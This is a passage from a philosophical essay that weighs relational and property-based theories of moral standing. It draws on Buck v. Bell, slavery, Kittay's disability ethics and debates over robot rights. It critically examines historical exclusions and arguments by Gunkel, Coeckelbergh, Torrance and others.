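Psychologists also disagree about whether people deny the humanity of outsiders at all. Earlier studies mostly asked about traits that are both human and desirable, so a participant who disliked a group would appear to be dehumanising it. *Dehumanization after all* reports that Enock and colleagues found no dehumanisation of outgroups in 2021 when they balanced good traits with bad ones. It responds with two preregistered experiments that use the same material but a different measure, and its title suggests that they did find dehumanisation. In *Attribution of undesirable character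 traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024), Brennan, Enock and Over ran six preregistered studies of attitudes to criminals. Participants' support for harsh punishment depended on how many bad traits they saw in the criminal, not on whether they denied him human ones.

Which relation outsiders lack depends on who is right in this dispute. If Waytz and Epley are right, outsiders are rather like Emil, because people who have no ties to them stop noticing that they have minds. If Brennan and colleagues are right, outsiders are more like enemies. People who think a man cruel and treacherous bear him no goodwill, but they relate to him quite intensely and recognize him as a human being, since objects cannot be treacherous. A relationalist who takes R to be recognition as a fellow human being could then say that hated outsiders never lost their standing,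 but one who takes R to be acceptance could not.

Even if the finding were well replicated, it would not make relationalism false. It would explain how people come to disregard others, which they may do whatever moral standing depends on. But it would weaken the hope that thinking more about our relationships will make us more considerate in general, because the participants in these experiments did think about their relationships and apparently became less considerate of strangers.

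### Carrie Buck

In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the superintendents of certain state institutions sterilise inmates with hereditary forms of "insanity" or "imbecility". The case concerned Carrie Buck, an inmate of the State Colony of Epileptics and Feeble Minded, who was eighteen when a county court heard it in 1924. In *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes (1927) wrote for the court that society may prevent the "manifestly unfit from continuing their kind", and he ended his argument: "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Justice Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons. According to Teaching American History's introduction to the opinion, doctors sterilised almost 70,000 people in the United States, about 20,000 of them in California, and North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977.

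Holmes seems to have given Buck some standing, though a low one. He goes through the petition, the notice to the inmate and her guardian, the hearing and the appeals, and finds that the law protects the patient's rights very carefully. He also repeats the lower court's finding that the operation would promote Buck's own welfare, which no one would claim about a thing. But he places her among those who "sap the strength of the State", quotes nothing she said, and gives her interest in having children very little weight against the public's interest in not being "swamped with incompetence".

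Buck also had relations. Holmes introduces her as "the daughter of a feeble minded mother" and as the mother of a child, and he uses these ties against her, because the state needed three generations to argue that her condition was hereditary. After the operation, according to the online article *Buck v. Bell*, the institution paroled her as a domestic worker to a family in Bland, Virginia. The authorities therefore considered her fit to live and work in a household, but not to have more children of her own. Like slaveholders, they knew that she had a family and refused to let this give her any claim on them.

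### Kittay against McMahan and Singer

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, has argued for many years that people with such disabilities are the moral equals of everyone else. *Eastern APA 2017 Whence Moral Personhood* (2017), the Blog of the APA's report of a talk she gave to the American Philosophical Association, summarises her objection that neither Locke nor Kant could regard her daughter as an equal. Locke made moral equality depend on abilities that he thought "idiots" lacked, and Kant made it depend on rationality. She thinks utilitarians like Peter Singer do no better.

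Singer and Jeff McMahan became interested in disability because of animals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they contrast the painful and often lethal experiments that researchers perform on chimpanzees with our horror at the thought of doing the same to human beings whose cognitive abilities are no greater. McMahan (2009) writes in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that the philosophers who introduced this comparison started from the common belief that cognitively limited human beings are as inviolable as anyone else, and criticised common beliefs about animals as inconsistent with it.

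One can remove the inconsistency by treating animals better, by lowering the standing of the human beings, or by moving both towards the middle, as McMahan has proposed. Singer thinks equal suffering matters equally whoever suffers it, so on his view a disabled person who can suffer has moral standing. But both Singer and McMahan deny that she has higher standing than an animal with the same capacities just because she is human.

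Kittay rejects their factual premise as well as their moral one. She doubts that there are human beings whose psychological capacities are no higher than an animal's. McMahan answers with the example of a human foetus of about seven months that has just become conscious. He says that anyone who denies that its capacities are lower than a chimpanzee's should name a capacity that the foetus has and the chimpanzee lacks, and explain why it matters to moral standing. This is a fair challenge about foetuses, but it doesn't show much about Kittay's daughter, whose abilities are easier for her mother to see than for a philosopher who has never met her.

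Kittay rejects the moral premise that only an individual's own capacities matter. McMahan compares people who favour their own species to nationalists, but Kittay thinks a family is the better comparison, because a child belongs to her family whether or not she has the abilities of its other members.

Kittay, McMahan and Singer also disagree about how far to trust strong convictions. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, Kittay thinks that no argument should persuade us to give up our conviction that it is terribly wrong to perform dangerous experiments on a human being who cannot consent and will not benefit. McMahan thinks that even convictions this firm must survive scrutiny, especially if they conflict with others we hold. Singer would give such convictions no presumptive weight.

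### A disabled woman whom nobody cares for

Kittay grounds equal standing partly in relations of care, so she has to address the case of a disabled woman who lives in an institution, whose parents are dead and whom none of the staff like. If the woman's standing came from being loved, she would have lost it.

Kittay answers that the woman is still some mother's child. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she recalls that her mother, after serving the family dinner, would sit down and remark that she was a mother's child too. Kittay's mother was claiming a little of the care she gave to others, and she could do this without her own mother in the room. Similarly, the staff owe the woman in the institution the treatment due to somebody's child, even if her mother is dead or never loved her.

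This protects her from being forgotten, which no account based on present affection can do. It may also explain how a relationship between two people could concern a third. A parent who demands that strangers treat his daughter decently can hardly deny that her roommate's parents could have demanded the same for their own child.

But Kittay secures this protection by choosing a relation that can hold even when someone is completely neglected. Being somebody's child seems to be more a fact about the woman's origins than a way anyone now relates to her. Calves are also some mother's children, so Kittay needs a further reason to say that only human children are one another's equals. Her comparison with a family may provide one, but it is a reason only for members of the family, and the Martian is still not a member.

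Kittay can reply that being someone's child means what it does because of our practices of caring for children. Under these practices, people owe a child care even if her parents feel nothing for her, and a child who doesn't receive it is neglected. This reply works for societies with the right practices. But some societies left unwanted infants outdoors to die, and Virginia, which had ordinary practices of parenthood, excluded Carrie Buck from them by sterilising her in 1927. To criticise these societies, Kittay would need a standard for judging practices as well as the parent-child relation.

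*Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (2016) argues that neither Kittay's theory nor McMahan's adequately supports the conclusions each philosopher wants to draw about disputed cases, including infants with severe cognitive disabilities and infants without support. It argues that the real justification lies in deeply held convictions about who must and must not belong to the community of moral equals. This may well describe accurately how philosophers reach their conclusions, but it is a weak justification, because Holmes also had convictions about who should not belong.

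McMahan and Singer can easily explain why the woman in the institution keeps her standing when the staff ignore her, since her capacities do not change. But on their accounts, if her capacities are slight, her standing would be no higher than that of an animal with the same capacities, even if a devoted family visited her every day. Most people would like to say that neither neglect nor disability can make her less than an equal. Kittay is closer to explaining this, provided she can show why being somebody's child matters so much.

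### How far the cases count against relationalism

A relationalist can accept every fact about Scott, Gibson and Buck. The facts become evidence against relationalism only if we add that the people in power wronged them even while refusing to recognise them as equals. Critics make the same kind of judgement about Emil. It is more secure here, because a relationalist who dismisses what we think about Scott can't blame the oddities of a thought experiment. (Whether supposed properties such as low intelligence caused these exclusions is a separate question, and relationalists have made a good deal of it.)

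Emil is also the better test because his neighbours were unanimous, and real societies hardly ever are. Curtis and McLean dissented from Taney, Butler dissented from Holmes, and slaves held funerals for one another. A relationalist can therefore say of almost any actual outcast that somebody recognised him, and that this was enough to give him moral standing. But if recognition by a few people binds everybody else, the rest of society has much less power over moral standing than Gunkel and Coeckelbergh suggest when they talk of deciding and conferring it. Standing also becomes very easy to acquire, since a handful of devoted owners might secure it for a robot.

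The cases are hardest for relationalists who say only that relations matter, or that closer ones are better. Emerson, Miss Ada and the officials who sent Buck to Bland all had relations with the people they controlled, and Miss Ada's were affectionate. A relationalist has to explain why these were the wrong kind of relations. If the explanation is that those in control ignored what Scott, Gibson and Buck could feel and want, it relies on properties. If it is that the relations fell short of a standard that binds a whole society whether or not anyone there accepts it, then that society's acceptance cannot be what gives its members moral standing.

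## The reply that property tests did the excluding

Relationalists can reply that slaveholders usually denied slaves moral standing because they supposedly lacked some quality, and rarely because nobody recognised them. Thomas Jefferson wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) that black people were "in reason much inferior" to whites, and doubted that any could follow Euclid. Morgan Godwyn, an Anglican clergyman who had worked in Virginia and Barbados, wrote *The Negro's and Indians Advocate* (1680) against planters who claimed that Africans were not fully human and had no souls to save. The officials who sterilised Carrie Buck called her feeble-minded. If excluders have usually appealed to properties, critics who cite their victims against relationalism may be blaming the wrong theory.

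### Who chooses the property

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that the property-based view has often served to justify abuse, because powerful groups could "dictate moral standing" to everyone else. Gunkel (2013), in *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines*, takes the underlying thought from the environmental philosopher Thomas Birch. Somebody must choose a test of moral standing before anyone can apply it. The people who choose it already count, at least in their own eyes, and they will probably choose a property they are sure they have. Those who fail the test had no part in choosing it, and those who pass need not listen to their complaints. Birch concludes that adopting any criterion is "an act of power over, and ultimately an act of violence" toward others.

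Gunkel thinks this applies even to generous criteria. Defenders of animals admitted creatures that can suffer but left out plants. Environmental ethicists then admitted living things but left out artefacts. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, later gave some consideration to everything that exists. Floridi seems to exclude nothing, but Gunkel objects that he includes others only by treating them as the same as those already included, which ignores what is different about each of them. Someone also still had to be in a position to decide for everybody what deserves consideration.

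By this stage the word "violence" has very little to do with what happened to Dred Scott, because a test that everyone passes deprives nobody. Birch's point about power also applies to relationalists, since somebody has to decide which relations count. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that standing depends on "objectively observable, extrinsic social relationships". That is also a criterion, and the people whose relationships settle the matter are again those who already belong. The "mutual recognition" with which they hope to replace domination would, as a requirement, exclude as many human beings as a requirement of reason, since a newborn baby can't recognise anyone in return.

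A narrower claim about power is correct, namely that the people who failed these tests rarely helped design them, and that the designers often profited from the results. This is a good reason to distrust a particular test, but a weaker reason to give up on tests altogether. Similarly, if a judge owns shares in a company involved in a case, that is a reason to find another judge, not to doubt that the case has a right answer.

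### Properties posited after the decision

Godwyn suspected that the planters denied their slaves' humanity because doing so was profitable. If he was right, they wanted the labour first and found the theory afterwards, which fits Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's claim that people "find" the relevant properties only after deciding how to treat someone. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, they call the properties "retroactively (presup)posited", meaning that people treat them as though they had been premises all along. The claim is at least as plausible when people exclude someone as when they take in a stray dog.

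Some psychological evidence supports it. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* cites several studies that connect the denial of animal sentience with eating meat and using animals in laboratories. In one, Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) showed meat-eaters pictures of farm animals and described what would happen to the animals. The meat-eaters credited an animal with less of a mind if they had read that it would be slaughtered than if they had read that it would go on grazing.

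But relationalists cannot use this evidence and also say that property tests caused the exclusion. If the decision to exclude came first, the planters excluded Africans because of how they wanted to relate to them, and the talk of souls only made the exclusion respectable. The relationalist can make the weaker claim that such talk helps to keep an exclusion going, because it lets otherwise decent people think that nobody is being wronged. That claim is plausible and serious, but excluders can find other excuses, as did the pamphleteer who called slavery a "natural relation".

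Bastian's meat-eaters made a mistake only if a cow's mind does not depend on what anyone plans to do with the cow. Torrance describes a kind of relationalism on which even calling something conscious involves an implicit relation to the person who says it. A relationalist of this kind can still call the meat-eaters' judgement self-serving. But self-serving judgements are wrong mainly because they are so often false, and on this view it is hard to say what the meat-eaters got wrong about the cow.

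### False beliefs and bad criteria

Defenders of the property-based view reply that a test can go wrong in two ways. The tester may have a false belief about who has the property, which evidence can correct, or may have chosen a property that doesn't matter. Jefferson made the first kind of mistake about black people's abilities, but in 1809 he wrote to the French priest Henri Grégoire that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". Isaac Newton was cleverer than other people, Jefferson added, and this did not make him their master. One can reject talent as a criterion, as Jefferson did, and still think that another, such as the capacity to suffer, might be a good one.

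Carrie Buck's case shows why the second kind of mistake matters more. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found evidence that Buck was not disabled, and that her daughter, the supposed third generation of imbeciles, had been on her school's honour roll. Had the court known this, it might have spared Buck, but it would still have let the state sterilise the next patient whose disability was real. The countercharge is strongest here, because an advocate who rescues one person by showing that she meets the standard may strengthen a standard that excludes everyone who does not meet it.

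Mosakas discusses what he calls "the problem of moral exclusion" as one objection to his view that moral standing requires consciousness. He treats it separately from the problem of knowing other minds, which seems right, because someone who could read every mind would still have to decide which minds matter. His requirements are easy to meet. Sentience, roughly the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is enough for standing, and so is sapience, which covers higher capacities such as self-awareness and reasoning. Buck qualifies, and so does the next patient, however severe her disability, as long as she can suffer.

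Mosakas still excludes robots that are not conscious. But exclusion is wrong only if the excluded party has a claim to be included. Gunkel cannot simply list such robots with slaves and women as wrongly excluded, because whether they belong on that list is the point in dispute. Mosakas also allows that some things without consciousness have a degree of moral worth because of their relations to people, for instance as symbols, so failing his test does not make every treatment of a robot permissible.

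The relationalist may answer that evidence will never force an excluder to change his mind, because suffering is private. Gunkel mentions Simroid, a dental training robot that cries out when a student "hurts" it. If we demanded proof, we would have no more reason to believe a patient than Simroid. But a planter who demanded proof that a whipped man was in pain would be applying a standard he never applied to his own children. Mosakas suggests that we settle for degrees of belief, based on how a creature is built as well as how it behaves. On that approach, a patient's cry is much better evidence of pain than Simroid's, because the patient has a nervous system like ours and the robot's makers designed it to cry out.

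Gunkel also objects that any comparison of properties can work in either direction. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza had argued that if some possible AI does not differ from human beings in any morally relevant respect, it deserves similar consideration. Gunkel answered that one could "just as easily" start from the premise that the AI deserves nothing and conclude that some human beings deserve nothing either. In *Gunkel's Criticism of the No-Relevant-Difference Argument for Robot Rights* (2023), Schwitzgebel denies that this is as easy. He argues that we should reason from the more certain starting point, and hardly anything in ethics is more certain than that at least some human beings matter.

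Gunkel's own paper contains a historical example of the abuse he fears. After Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, Thomas Taylor anonymously wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes* to show that her reasoning led to absurd conclusions. He relied on readers being more certain that animals had no rights than that women had any. Many readers today would accept the comparison and conclude that animals have rights too. Both sides used the same form of argument, and Taylor's mistake was to assume that animals had no rights.

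Schwitzgebel concedes that someone sure enough that robots don't matter could misuse the argument against a group of humans by calling them robotlike. He suspects that for most such people the comparison would be "only an afterthought or metaphor". This is close to what Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say about properties in general, and again suggests that the exclusion comes from something other than the test.

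### Rights for robots and vulnerable human beings

Property tests might also do harm if machines pass them. In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, the legal scholar Fasel (2025) thinks people have reason to worry that robot rights will erode human rights. He traces the main threat to the common practice of basing a robot's entitlements on its individual characteristics. In a talk with the same title, Fasel (2023) said vulnerable human beings would be especially at risk.

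Suppose a parliament gives rights to certain robots because they can make plans and understand their own situation. Someone will soon point out that a man with advanced dementia can do neither. The law does not take away his rights, because it makes these abilities sufficient for having rights, not necessary. But people easily mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one, and if better planners had stronger rights, the man would have weaker rights than the robots. Fasel's fear is therefore a reasonable prediction about law, even though it would come true through bad reasoning.

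Fasel proposes that the law give rights to robots as members of a "quasi-species", a group whose members belong to no biological species but resemble one another more than they resemble anything else. It must also be impossible to divide the group further. Human beings would presumably keep their rights as members of their own species, whatever their individual abilities.

This supports the countercharge's point that testing individuals is dangerous. It helps relationalists less than it seems to, since a robot resembles other robots whether or not anyone accepts it. Groups have also been at least as useful to excluders as individual tests. Taney ruled against Scott as a member of a race, and Scott's own abilities could not have changed the result. The rule against further division is presumably meant to stop anyone from dividing humanity this way. But Josiah Nott and George Gliddon claimed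 in *Types of Mankind* (1854) that the races had separate origins, and they would have said that humanity was already several groups. We know from evidence about human ancestry that they were wrong, so Fasel's proposal also relies on people being willing to correct false beliefs.

### Banneker's almanac and Stowe's novel

If property tests were the main cause of exclusion, we might expect appeals to people's relationships to have done the most to end it. Abolitionists appealed to both relationships and properties.

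In August 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free black farmer and astronomer in Maryland, sent Jefferson the manuscript of an almanac he had calculated. He wrote in the accompanying letter that God had given all people "the same faculties", and he quoted Jefferson's own Declaration of Independence. The almanac was good evidence, because it required mathematics that Jefferson had thought beyond black people. Jefferson replied courteously within two weeks that nobody wished more than he did to see such proofs, and he forwarded the almanac to Paris. But in 1809 he told a friend that Banneker might have had help from a white neighbour, and that his letter showed "a mind of very common stature". Abolition societies promoted the almanac, and it may have impressed people who had less to lose by accepting that black people were equally capable.

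Harriet Beecher Stowe appealed to sympathy. Her infant son had died of cholera in 1849, and she later wrote that at his grave she learned "what a poor slave mother may feel when her child is torn away". In *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), an Ohio senator has just voted to punish people who help runaway slaves. That evening a runaway, Eliza, arrives in his kitchen with her small son, and before morning he has driven them to safety. Stowe explains that until then "fugitive" had been only a word to him and he had never experienced "the real presence of distress". The book sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year.

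The philosopher Richard Rorty thought that moral progress generally happens in Stowe's way. In *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality*, his 1993 lecture for Amnesty International, he discusses Serbs who were murdering Bosnian Muslims. He argues that it would be useless to tell them that Muslims are rational and therefore have rights. They would agree that human beings have rights but deny that Muslims are human in the sense that matters. Jefferson could likewise own slaves while declaring that all men are created equal. Rorty thinks such people are as rational as anyone else but have lacked sympathy and security, meaning a life safe enough that their self-respect doesn't depend on despising others. He thinks they need "sentimental education", which consists largely of sad stories about what it is like to be someone far from home, or someone whose mother would grieve for her.

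Rorty's account explains why Banneker's evidence had so little effect on Jefferson. But acquaintance had little more effect. Most historians now accept that Jefferson had children with Sally Hemings, whom he owned until his death. He freed some of her children and let others leave, but after he died his executors sold about 130 other people at auction. His closeness to one family led him to favour it. Stowe's sympathy had limits too, since at the end of her novel Eliza and her husband leave for Liberia. And it took a war to free the slaves of the American South, whom neither the almanac nor the novel had freed.

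It is also doubtful that Stowe appealed to a relation instead of a property. Her white readers had no relation to Eliza. They learned, or remembered, that a slave mother can love her child and dread losing him. If slave mothers had felt nothing when a trader took their children, the novel would have been a fraud, however many readers wept over it. Banneker's letter and Stowe's novel gave their readers the same kind of information, though readers of the novel found it much harder to ignore.

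Rorty offers doubtful support to relationalists who complain that property tests leave everything to the powerful, because the sentimental education he favors also leaves the weak waiting until the strong feel sorry for them. He knows that people resent this. He thinks the resentment explains why they long for something more compelling than sentiment, but he doesn't think it shows that such a thing exists.

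### Causes of recognition and grounds of standing

A man notices that his neighbour's curtains have been shut for three days. They are friends, so he goes round, and finds her on the kitchen floor with a broken hip. Their friendship led him to notice, but she has a claim to help because she is hurt and cannot get up. A woman in the same state two streets away, with no friends, has just as strong a claim.

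Most of the evidence in this dispute is about what causes people to recognise others or refuse to. It suggests that people often recognise others because of stories, shared homes and familiar faces, and refuse because of fear or money. One can accept Rorty's history in full and still agree with Nyholm that mental properties matter to how we should treat one another. Equally, a property theorist cannot refute relationalism by showing that evidence about slaves' abilities changed some people's minds.

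Rorty himself says that the culture of human rights seems to owe nothing to increased moral knowledge and everything to "sad and sentimental stories", and infers from this causal claim that there is probably no moral knowledge of the kind Plato hoped for. The causal claim is exaggerated, since the stories taught people something. The inference is also weak. Many smokers have quit because a parent died of lung cancer rather than because they read the statistics, but smoking would have been dangerous even if smokers had only ever learned of the danger that way.

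Rorty could reply that looking for a ground that has never moved anybody is a waste of time. This is a fair challenge to philosophers, but relationalists can't adopt it without giving up their own theory, which answers the question Rorty wants to drop.

The countercharge fails as an argument about what grounds moral standing, but it works better as a warning about how people use property tests. People have used these tests to excuse what they already wanted to do, and have usually set the tests themselves. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that their approach works as a mirror because it makes us look at the people judging as well as those being judged. A property theorist has good reason to examine the judges too. She also has reason to be wary of defending anyone's moral standing by showing how intelligent they are.

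In a town that based moral standing on properties, the residents might still have left Emil on the ice after declaring him a half-wit. But he, or a visitor who took his side, could have answered that he wasn't one, and that half-wits freeze like anyone else. If his standing depends on whether the residents accept him, neither answer is relevant.

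## The charge of relativism and the reply from shared standards

A visitor who takes Emil's side thinks the residents are mistaken about him. But if moral standing depends on how people relate to someone, it is hard to see what their mistake could be, since the visitor and the residents relate to Emil differently. This is the charge of relativism, which Müller, Mosakas and Barrow have all made. The complaint is both that relationalism cannot settle a disagreement between people who relate differently to the same entity and that it cannot allow for a mistake that everybody makes.

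### Two views of Boomer

Barrow uses the case of Boomer, a military robot that had saved many lives, to illustrate the complaint about disagreement. The soldiers who worked with Boomer awarded it two medals and held a funeral for it. Other robots of the same model got no such treatment, so the soldiers' attachment was to Boomer in particular. People who had never served with Boomer would presumably have seen it as just another piece of equipment.

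Suppose Boomer had come back from a patrol damaged but repairable, and a technician from another base wanted to strip it for parts. The soldiers say that this would wrong Boomer. The technician, who is interested only in Boomer's wheels, says that nobody can wrong a machine. On Barrow's reading, a relationalist has to call both of them right, because each draws the correct conclusion from his own relation to the robot. Barrow infers that relationalism cannot guide action. A property-based view at least gives everybody the same answer, because Boomer either has the relevant property or lacks it.

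The complaint about guidance is overstated. On this account the soldiers should protect Boomer and the technician may take the wheels, so each knows what to do. Many respectable moral views give different people conflicting aims. Two mothers on a sinking boat may each have a duty to save her own child first, even if there is only one lifebelt. Property-based views don't always give guidance either, as the doubts about crabs show.

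Relationalism gives no guidance to the commander, who has to decide about the wheels and has no feelings about Boomer either way. The mothers can agree that both children count and that each mother has a special obligation to her own, but the soldiers and the technician disagree about whether Boomer counts at all. If each side is right from its own point of view, the commander has no reason to listen to one more than to the other.

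Barrow also goes too far when he concludes that relationalism amounts to an "extreme" relativism, on which no moral judgement is objectively true. A fact can involve a relation without being relative to anybody's point of view. A woman is an aunt because of her relation to a niece or nephew, and a stranger who denied that she was an aunt would be wrong. Similarly, a relationalist could say that the soldiers' bond with Boomer is a fact, that it gives Boomer moral standing, and that the technician is wrong. This fits Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's claim that anyone can observe the relationships they have in mind.

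Such a relationalist would escape relativism but would need a rule about whose relation counts. If one devoted group is enough, the technician has to respect Boomer, but also any pencil that somebody treasures. If the whole army or country must share the relation, the soldiers were wrong about Boomer and their funeral was a mistake. Either rule would settle the case and apply even to people who reject it, but relationalists have been reluctant to name one.

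This worries some philosophers who don't defend the property-based view. In *Not Relational Enough?*, Puzio (2024) wants ethics to give relationships with animals and machines a deeper place than Coeckelbergh and Gunkel do. But she still thinks it is a problem for their accounts that one entity can appear differently to different people. She argues that we have concepts like dignity to protect every human life, however others perceive or relate to it.

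### The robot gardener

A rule about whose relation counts would not help if everyone related to an entity in the same way and was wrong. Torrance imagines a humanoid robot that works as a household's gardener. Its owner treats it badly whenever the mowing or weeding falls short, and the robot, as designed, shows convincing signs of distress. Torrance asks whether the robot really feels distress and whether it is all right for the owner to treat it this way. He thinks both questions have correct answers and that a whole society could get them wrong.

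A society could go wrong about such robots in either direction. It might protect vast numbers of them that were no more sentient than a ride-on mower, and spend on them resources that human beings needed. Or it might agree that the robots were mere machines when in fact they were suffering. Torrance doubts that relationalism can make sense of the words "in fact" here. As he understands the view, the answers emerge from a society's attitudes, so those attitudes have nothing to be wrong about.

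A relationalist may reply that Torrance has assumed what he needs to prove, but he also argues from a thought experiment that reverses the roles of humans and robots. Some 400 years from now, robots hold a convention to celebrate the 500th anniversary of Alan Turing's birth. The delegates debate whether human beings are conscious, and some maintain that there is no fact of the matter. Torrance suspects that few human listeners would be comfortable with this, and he is surely right, since a listener with a toothache would not think that her pain depended on the outcome of the debate.

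The example is more persuasive about pain than about moral standing. As Torrance notes, some people believe in facts about consciousness but not in facts about ethics. The delegates might agree that toothache hurts human beings terribly and still decide that human pain doesn't count. Torrance can call this a mistake only because he also thinks that ethics is centrally about how our actions affect the well-being of others, and that a being's capacity for satisfaction and suffering therefore determines an important part of its standing. A relationalist can reject this premise, but then has to accept that the woman's pain won't matter until the robots take an interest in it.

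The distinction between the two mistakes also matters in human cases. Torrance observes that oppressors all over the world falsely deny that their victims can suffer. But a slaveholder who whipped one man to frighten the others knew that whipping hurt. If he was mistaken, his mistake was about whether the pain counted, and a relational account has to allow for this kind of mistake too.

Torrance grants that people come to understand their own feelings partly by living with others, but he adds that social life also depends on feelings, because people's needs, pleasures and pains give it much of its point. He also rejects the view that we have only consensus to go on in hard cases. He lists eleven conditions that researchers could look for in an artificial agent, among them a structure like that of a conscious brain, something like a metabolism, a childhood, and an ability to get on with others.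 Scientists may likewise disagree about what would establish that there is life on a distant planet, but whether there is life there doesn't depend on what they agree on.

### Standards that people make together

Gunkel responds to the charge by asking what is so bad about being relative. As Barrow reports, he points out that the word has no negative sense in physics. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because nobody has explained how to convert the soldiers' view of Boomer into the technician's. In physics, a passenger on a train and a man on the platform will give different speeds for the same cup of tea, but each can calculate the other's figure from his own, and they agree about the laws of motion.

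Gunkel and Coeckelbergh take a more constructive idea from Robert Scott, an American scholar of rhetoric. Scott wrote in 1967 that relativism does not imply a society without standards, but describes circumstances in which standards have to be "established cooperatively and renewed repeatedly". This is an attractive description of much of moral life. Parliaments, churches and families work out standards by arguing, and have to argue again in each generation.

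On an imaginary island, the free inhabitants have owned slaves for three hundred years. They set up this arrangement together and reaffirm it at a festival every year. None of them thinks that slaves count for their own sake. Judged by Scott's description alone, nothing seems wrong with their standards.

Scott's defender will reply that the free islanders never cooperated with the slaves. This is a good reply, and it condemns the island at once. But the islanders never cooperated with their ploughs either, and that doesn't spoil the procedure. The slaves must therefore have had a claim to take part before any procedure gave them one. The defender could say that everyone who can argue has such a claim, or everyone who can suffer under the rules, but then the claim rests on a property instead of a relation. The slaves' children raise a further problem, because they may hear at the festival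 that they don't count and grow up believing it. Everyone on the island would then agree, and the defender would need to explain why this was the wrong kind of agreement.

Barrow sees a similar problem in how relationalists treat robots. A human decides whether to let the robot into the house and then judges whether the relationship is satisfactory, by a standard the robot does not help set.

Charles Ess's ethical pluralism starts from norms that cultures share. Two peoples may both believe in honouring the dead, though one buries them and the other burns them, and neither has to think the other wicked. Barrow doubts that Gunkel is entitled to this view, because pluralists accept several basic values and Gunkel rejects any fixed starting point. Barrow seems to have in mind a different pluralism, about how many basic values there are, whereas Ess's is about how cultures apply the norms they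 share. But the objection still applies to Ess's pluralism, because Barrow asks, following Mosakas, what would make one interpretation of a norm better than another. If nothing does, pluralism is relativism again, and if something does, Gunkel has accepted the sort of guiding principle he wanted to do without.

The island shows why a pluralist has to name the shared norm. If the norm is that people should respect persons, the islanders accept it but interpret "persons" to exclude slaves, which looks like the kind of local variation that pluralism permits. A norm against causing needless suffering, which the islanders break every day, protects slaves because they can suffer, whether or not anybody accepts them.

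A pluralist could also choose a norm about relations, for instance that nobody may rule another entirely for his own benefit. This rules out what happens on the island without appealing to intelligence or consciousness. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's hostility to domination suggests they would like this norm, and it may be the best standard available to them. But a farmer uses his plough entirely for his own benefit, so the pluralist would have to specify what counts as "another". The norm would also have to apply to the islanders regardless of what they had agreed at their festival.

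Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also appeal to perspectivism, which they take from the philosopher Rosi Braidotti and the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro. Viveiros de Castro writes about Amazonian peoples who hold that a jaguar sees itself as a person and sees what we call blood as manioc beer. He denies that this is relativism. On his view, the relation itself is true, much as a woman really is one man's sister and another man's wife. Braidotti, who calls perspectivism "the antidote to relativism", says that it respects the viewpoints of people in different bodily and social positions, with different degrees of power.

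Perspectivism handles the island case better than an appeal to agreement does, because the slaves have a perspective too. Braidotti's attention to power helps to explain why the festival speeches leave it out. A perspectivist can therefore deny that the free islanders speak for the whole island. But a jaguar sees a man as prey, and nobody concludes that he should let it eat him, so she still has to show why the free islanders should give way to the slaves.

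Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that we should take responsibility for the differences between perspectives, and for their consequences, instead of looking for a vantage point above them all. If this means responsibility towards everyone who has a perspective, it protects the slaves, because each of them has a point of view. That is a fact about the slave, and it remains true even if no master ever tries to see things his way.

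### Declared standing as a social fact

Coeckelbergh replied in 2023 that once people have declared someone's standing, in words and in repeated acts, it is a stable social fact, like money or marriage, that no individual can change alone. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that only some claims about standing make sense within a given linguistic community, which further limits what people can say and do.

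This is a fair answer to Müller's complaint that on the relational view anything goes. A man who declares that left-handed people don't count does not change their standing, because most people around him don't share his view. The answer also helps the commander if society generally regards robots as equipment. Coeckelbergh accepts that standing may still vary between societies, so he avoids relativism about individuals but not about cultures.

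On the island, however, stability keeps the slaves excluded. That slaves don't count is a social fact there, as solid as the currency, and no islander can change it by thinking differently. The limits of language make this worse, because saying that an overseer had wronged a slave might sound as odd to the islanders as saying that he had wronged a shovel sounds to us. The same constraints that make the man in London ridiculous would make anyone who spoke up for the slaves ridiculous. Stability is good for those who already have standing, and we have reason to welcome it only if the right people have standing.

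Money is also a poor model for moral standing. A banknote has value because people accept it, but nobody thinks we would wrong the paper by refusing it. Declarations also tend to need authority. A registrar can marry two people by pronouncing them married because a convention gives her that power, but nobody has a similar power over moral standing. People who argue about whether fish have moral standing expect their reasons to show whether fish already have it.

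Coeckelbergh has considered a weaker version, in which declarations explain only how people come to ascribe standing. Critics do not object to that version. On the stronger version, the islanders cannot be wrong about their slaves as long as they agree with one another.

### Criticism from within and practical problems

Relationalists can still criticise the islanders. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that their position allows them to criticise exclusion and abuse. One way is to appeal to standards that a society already has. Suppose the islanders believe that no child should inherit her parents' debts. A critic could ask them why a slave's daughter should inherit her mother's bondage. Banneker argued like this when he quoted the Declaration of Independence to its author, Thomas Jefferson. People who would ignore a foreigner's principles may listen to such arguments, and almost every real society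 has inconsistencies that a critic could use.

But the islanders can become consistent either by freeing the daughter or by starting to collect debts from children. Gunkel can't easily say that freeing her is the obvious choice, because he told Schwitzgebel and Garza that one could "just as easily" use this kind of comparison to argue for exclusion. To explain why the islanders should free her, a critic has to say that bondage is bad for her and that this matters, which the islanders deny.

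Coeckelbergh also draws on pragmatism, a philosophical tradition in which moral questions are seen as problems that arise in particular situations and that people solve by trying things out. On this view, moral standing is a problem for people to deal with in their own society, not part of an eternal realm of values separate from the facts.

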